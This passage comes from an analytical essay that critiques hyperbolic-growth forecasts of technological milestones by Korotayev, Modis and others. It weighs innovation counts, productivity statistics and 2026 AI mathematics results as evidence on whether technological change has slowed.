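The most important step in Korotayev's argument is the one from population to milestones, and it needs a causal link between the two. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. This fall in fertility slows technology only if invention depends on the number of people.

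Yakovenko attributes the end of hyperbolic population growth to the decades people take to grow up and have children. That explanation doesn't automatically apply here either, because new ideas can spread and combine much faster than human generations succeed one another.

Kremer's theory links the milestone rate to population, but it implies that the rate rises for as long as population does. To get a slowdown from the 1970s, Korotayev needs the milestone rate to follow the percentage growth of population instead.

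Modis's version of the argument includes a delay. In his logistic fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, and his complexity curve peaks 23 to 25 years later. He notes that this is about the time a newborn takes to grow up and begin contributing to society. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that a falling population means falling innovation. Modis says the match doesn't prove a cause, and he is right to be careful, since two smooth bell-shaped curves will always have some delay between their peaks.

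A delay of this length would help Korotayev's argument in one respect. If technology follows population by about 25 years, a turn in 1973 would show up in the milestones only in the late 1990s, after both lists end, so we would expect the last points to still fit the curve.

All of these versions assume that people do the inventing. If machines can do research, the amount of research depends on how many machines people build and how capable the machines are, rather than on how many children were born 25 years earlier.

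The effect on growth could be large. The demographic transition broke the feedback in Kremer's theory, because people stopped turning better technology into larger families. Machines could restore it. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort, which takes the place of population in Kremer's equation:

dA/dt = γRA,

where γ is a constant. If better technology leads to proportionally more machine research, R is proportional to A and the equation becomes

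dA/dt = cA²,

where c is another constant. This is hyperbolic growth again, and its singularity date would depend on c and the current level of technology, not on the population curve that pointed to 2027.

Such a return to hyperbolic growth is possible but not certain. Discoveries may become harder to make as the easier ones run out, and experiments take time and equipment no matter how many machines plan them. If these effects reduce the equation to dA/dt = cA^p, the type of growth depends on p, which the fall in birth rates does not determine. Growth is hyperbolic if p is greater than 1, exponential if p equals 1, and slower than exponential if p is less than 1.

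In his latest forecast, Modis expects AI to add more complexity than the internet did, and the cluster of advances he predicts for about 2050 to add less. He counts AI as one more invention and does not consider what would happen if it became a source of further inventions.

The omission matters even more for Korotayev, because he and his co-authors consider it almost certain that AI will reach human level by 2027–2029. If they are right, the link between population and technology will break at about the dates he reads as signs of a slowdown. Any slowdown after that would have to come from limits that also affect machines, such as the supply of energy and chips or the time experiments take, and the population record cannot show when those limits will take effect.

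## Evidence on whether technological change has slowed

The years from 2000 to 2030 are a good test of the fitted dates because competing interpretations of the dates differ most in that period. The rates in the table come from the 2029 curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list.

| Reading | What it implies for 2000–2030 |
|---|---|
| The hyperbola continues towards 2029 | One milestone every 14 years in 2000, every 4 years in 2020 and every 18 months in 2026 |
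| Steady exponential growth, at the pace Kurzweil estimated in 2001 | The milestone rate doubles every ten years and is about eight times higher by 2030 |
| Slowdown from 1973, by analogy with population | Never more than about one milestone every 27 years |
| Slowdown from 2027–2029, as in Korotayev's summary | Rapid acceleration until the last few years, then a decline |
| Modis's logistic curve | No milestone until 2033 |

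The fourth reading predicts almost the same thing as the first until 2027, so evidence that technological change was already slowing before then would count against both Korotayev's later date and continued acceleration.

### Counts of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre in California, made a well-known case for a slowdown in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took a list of 8,583 important events in science and technology from a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He kept the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by world population.

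Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, people would have ever more to build on, and innovations per person would keep rising. If it had a limit, he expected innovations per person to rise, peak about halfway to the limit and then fall. He had an economic limit in mind. A canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, is physically possible, but nobody could justify the cost.

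Huebner's data looked consistent with a limit to technology. His fitted curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people, and falls below three in 2024, no higher than the highest rate of the Dark Ages. From the area under the curve, he estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its limit by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports that Huebner told New Scientist he was not predicting a new dark age, because a much larger population would still produce many more innovations in total.

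Huebner's rate is per person and Korotayev's milestone rate is not, which matters when comparing them. Multiplying Huebner's curve by world population gives about 23 events a year in 1873, a peak of about 41 around 1980, and about 23 again in 2024. The total therefore peaks about a century later than the rate per person, and close to Korotayev's turning point of 1973.

Huebner's data are hard to reconcile with Korotayev's explanation, although they appear to support him. Innovations per person fell for most of a century while population growth was still speeding up, so the fall in birth rates cannot have caused the decline. The data also conflict with Kremer's assumption that each person's chance of inventing something stays the same as population grows.

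The decline after 1980 rests on entries for the last two decades of a book published in 2004, and those entries are uneven. Huebner noticed that 37 of them are space shuttle flights from 1981 to 2003. He took this to mean that the true decline was steeper, since most of the missions added little. The shuttle entries also show how much the count depends on what two authors found worth recording.

Huebner's second measure, the number of US patents granted to residents divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005), it had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of the peak by 1999. John Smart, who headed a foundation that studies accelerating change, pointed out that the latest figures brought it to 95 per cent of the peak. A quantity running into a limit should not recover like that, so the patent evidence was already weak when Huebner's article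 appeared.

Critics also attacked the list of events. Kurzweil told Adler that it was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the founding ideas of nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation, and noted that only some of these have grown exponentially. Smart accepted the counts but argued that progress increasingly happens where people don't see it, for instance in the computing used to design and build a car. Huebner replied that a change historians of technology don't notice is probably minor.

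Huebner's reply works for a single change but not for thousands of small ones, which can add up to a much better car even if no reference book lists any of them. Smart's objection, on the other hand, relies on progress that nobody sees and so nobody can count, which means it could be used to explain away any decline.

Dividing by world population is also a problem because most of the world's people have had little opportunity to invent. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, discusses the point that innovators may be a shrinking share of the population. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* describes an index that divides Bunch and Hellemans's events by the population of developed countries only. That index agrees with another index of declining innovation, which has a correlation of 0.853 with one based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. The decline therefore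 isn't due only to population growth in poor countries or to reliance on Bunch and Hellemans's list.

A much larger count provides evidence against a slowdown. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to find 54,079 technological innovations in Wikipedia, with the date and country of each. Innovations per person have risen greatly over the very long run. In the United States they rose steadily for two centuries, including the decades after 1916 when Huebner's patent measure was falling. But they have stagnated in Britain since the nineteenth century, and they fell in Germany and France after the Second World War.

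The disagreement may come from the sources. A printed chronology has limited space for each period, while Wikipedia can cover any device that someone wants to write about, and people probably want to write more about recent ones. Buera and colleagues also found that over the last three centuries one or two countries, with less than a tenth of the world's population, produced half of all innovations. The world's average rate of innovation can therefore fall while the leading country's rate rises. Their data end in 1999 because later innovations may not all have Wikipedia articles yet, so the data cannot be used to test whether innovation slowed after 2000.

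### Productivity and research effort

Figures for labour productivity, or output per hour of work, do cover that period. Better technology is one of the main reasons productivity rises over long periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these growth rates for US businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
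| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

If technology improved in proportion to the milestone rate, and the milestones had stayed on the 2029 curve, technology's growth rate would have risen sixfold between 1973 and 2020. Productivity growth showed no such rise. It was below its long-run average from 2007 to 2019, which fits a slowdown, but it has since returned to slightly above that average. The data look most like steady exponential growth, with output per hour doubling about every 32 years.

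These figures are a rough guide to technology because they cover one country and also depend on workers' skills and the amount of equipment they use. The latest cycle includes the pandemic. Short-term figures are also unstable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which the bureau later raised to 2.4 per cent. Productivity has grown much more slowly in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy, at only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.

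Technology can also improve at a steady pace while each improvement takes more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same pace only because companies kept hiring more researchers. This is better evidence than Huebner's that innovation is getting harder, because it compares a measured improvement with the number of people working on it, but it doesn't show that technology has slowed. Progress would slow if the supply of researchers stopped growing. The figures predate the use of AI for research.

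### The five missing milestones

Modis tested whether acceleration had continued, using his own list of milestones. His exponential fit predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021. Looking back about twenty years after his original study, he found many small advances but none that he considered a milestone, and he concluded that the exponential fit had failed.

The exponential fit failed regardless of the milestone count, because the curve puts infinitely many milestones before 2022. The count is much weaker evidence against milder forms of acceleration, since one missing milestone is a much weaker result than five. If the milestone rate doubled every decade from 2001, as Kurzweil estimated, there should have been between one and three milestones by 2021, depending on whether the starting rate comes from the last gap on the list or from the fitted curve.

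Modis did not define in advance what would count as a milestone. He was also the only judge, and he had favoured the logistic curve since 2002.

Even if all five predicted milestones had occurred, his method would probably have merged them into one. It groups neighbouring events into clusters, and his cluster for 1950 includes both the Second World War and Sputnik, which are at least 12 years apart. The five predicted milestones also span 12 years, and the last two are only a year apart.

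The forecast for 2033 is similarly open to interpretation. Modis would accept a cluster of advances in AI and related fields, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, as fulfilling it, just as he combined radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane around 1900. Some of that progress had happened by 2021. The same advances could therefore be considered too small to count in the test of the exponential but later help confirm the logistic forecast.

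The AI milestone that Modis later dated to 2023 fits neither of his original curves, because it comes after the exponential curve had become infinite and ten years before the date given by the logistic curve.

### A separate study of technological growth

Korotayev has also worked on a list limited to technology. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) divide the last 40,000 years into four "production principles": hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" one that began in 1955. Each has six phases, from the first appearance of new methods through their spread and dominance to preparations for the next principle. They calculate the rate of technological growth as one divided by the length of a phase, just as the milestone rate is one divided by the gap between milestones.

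The 19 completed phases give

y = 1.55/(2018 − t)^0.9, with R² = 0.98.

The date is close to those from the Modis–Kurzweil and Panov lists, and Grinin and colleagues take this as a sign that their calculation is sound. But their date depends on their last completed phase, which runs from 1955 to 1995. Adding 1.55 times its 40-year length to 1955 gives 2017. The dates from the other two lists depend largely on the last gap in each list, and those gaps cover almost the same decades.

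They then add four phases that have not finished or have not yet begun. They noticed that phases take up similar shares of each production principle, with the first phase lasting 29 to 33 per cent of the total. Using these proportions, they expect the present principle to end around 2090. The fit becomes

y = 3.32/(2106 − t)^0.98, with R² = 0.98.

This later date, 2103, is the main result of their calculation, but it depends mostly on the forecast for the last phase in the fit. That phase begins in 2070 and lasts ten years, and 2070 + 3.32 × 10 gives 2103. A different assumed length would change the singularity date.

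| Phase | Length in years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1929 | 39 | 0.026 |
| 1929–1955 | 26 | 0.038 |
| 1955–1995 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 1995–2030 (forecast end) | 35 | 0.029 |
| 2030–2055 (forecast) | 25 | 0.040 |
| 2055–2070 (forecast) | 15 | 0.067 |
| 2070–2080 (forecast) | 10 | 0.10 |

Grinin and colleagues write that technology accelerated in the first phase after 1955, has been slowing since the 1990s, and will speed up again from the mid-2030s or early 2040s. But their own rates fell by a third after 1955 and rise slightly after 1995. The fall comes from their scheme, in which a new principle starts with its longest phase, so it does not measure how fast people were inventing.

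They expect technological change to accelerate because populations are ageing. A growing number of old people will want better medicine, pension funds will have money to invest in it, and governments will want people to work for longer. They therefore expect medicine to lead the next wave, together with biotechnology, robotics and several other fields. Towards the end of the century, they expect an older and more conservative population to slow innovation.

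This account of demand is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Korotayev's conclusion about the milestone lists, that a long deceleration follows 2027–2029. Under this account, the strongest acceleration in history is still to come, and the lasting slowdown does not begin until the late twenty-first or early twenty-second century.

### Human-level AI in 2027–2029

In 2025 Korotayev republished his reanalysis, which dates the start of a long slowdown to 2027–2029. The same year, he published an article with Akaev and colleagues that describes human-level AI as almost certain to arrive in 2027–2029.

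They expect a fundamental change in how humanity evolves, beginning with a "bifurcation time" of 15 to 20 years in which history could follow several paths. This period would end between 2042 and 2049, counting from the singularity dates. A "symbiosis" of people and AI would become the leading force in development and keep humanity on a progressive path.

Both accounts expect evolution to slow in the long run. Korotayev's original argument for this extends a regularity he traces back four billion years. But if the mechanism of evolution changes in 2027–2029, a curve fitted to the old mechanism does not show how fast the new one will run, and the precedent of world population no longer applies.

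Their forecast is easy to refute because it gave human-level AI by the end of 2029 a probability close to one. A correct forecast would be weaker evidence for their method than a failure would be against it, because the heads of AI companies they cite made similar forecasts without using a list of milestones. As with Modis's test, the result also depends on someone defining human-level AI in advance.

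### The AI results of 2026

Recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in discovery. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns whether fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much of the method was OpenAI's own. On 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, produced by an internal Anthropic model, that refutes two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems.

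Huebner allowed that innovation per person might be falling because people were reaching the limits of the human brain, not the limits of technology, and he named AI among the inventions that could reverse the decline. These results, in which machines solved problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, favour the human brain as the limit, at least in mathematics.

Recent advances in AI don't confirm the singularity dates of 2027–2029, because steady exponential growth or a singularity in 2045 would also produce impressive results in 2026. Adding AI to the Modis–Kurzweil list moves the best-fitting date later, to 2043, because AI counts as a single milestone however fast it improves.

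Rapid progress in one technology doesn't show the long-run rate of technological change either. Chips improved exponentially throughout 2007–2019, when US productivity growth was unusually slow. A famous proof can also have little practical effect. One of the October results lowers the exponent in a running time from 2 to 1.9992. For a problem with a trillion items, that saves about 2 per cent of the steps, before counting any extra work the new method needs.

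AI would affect the long-run rate much more if it could do research in general, since it could then do the work of the growing number of researchers that further progress seems to require. People who follow the field disagree about how soon this could happen. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Two weeks later, in a debate published by Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.
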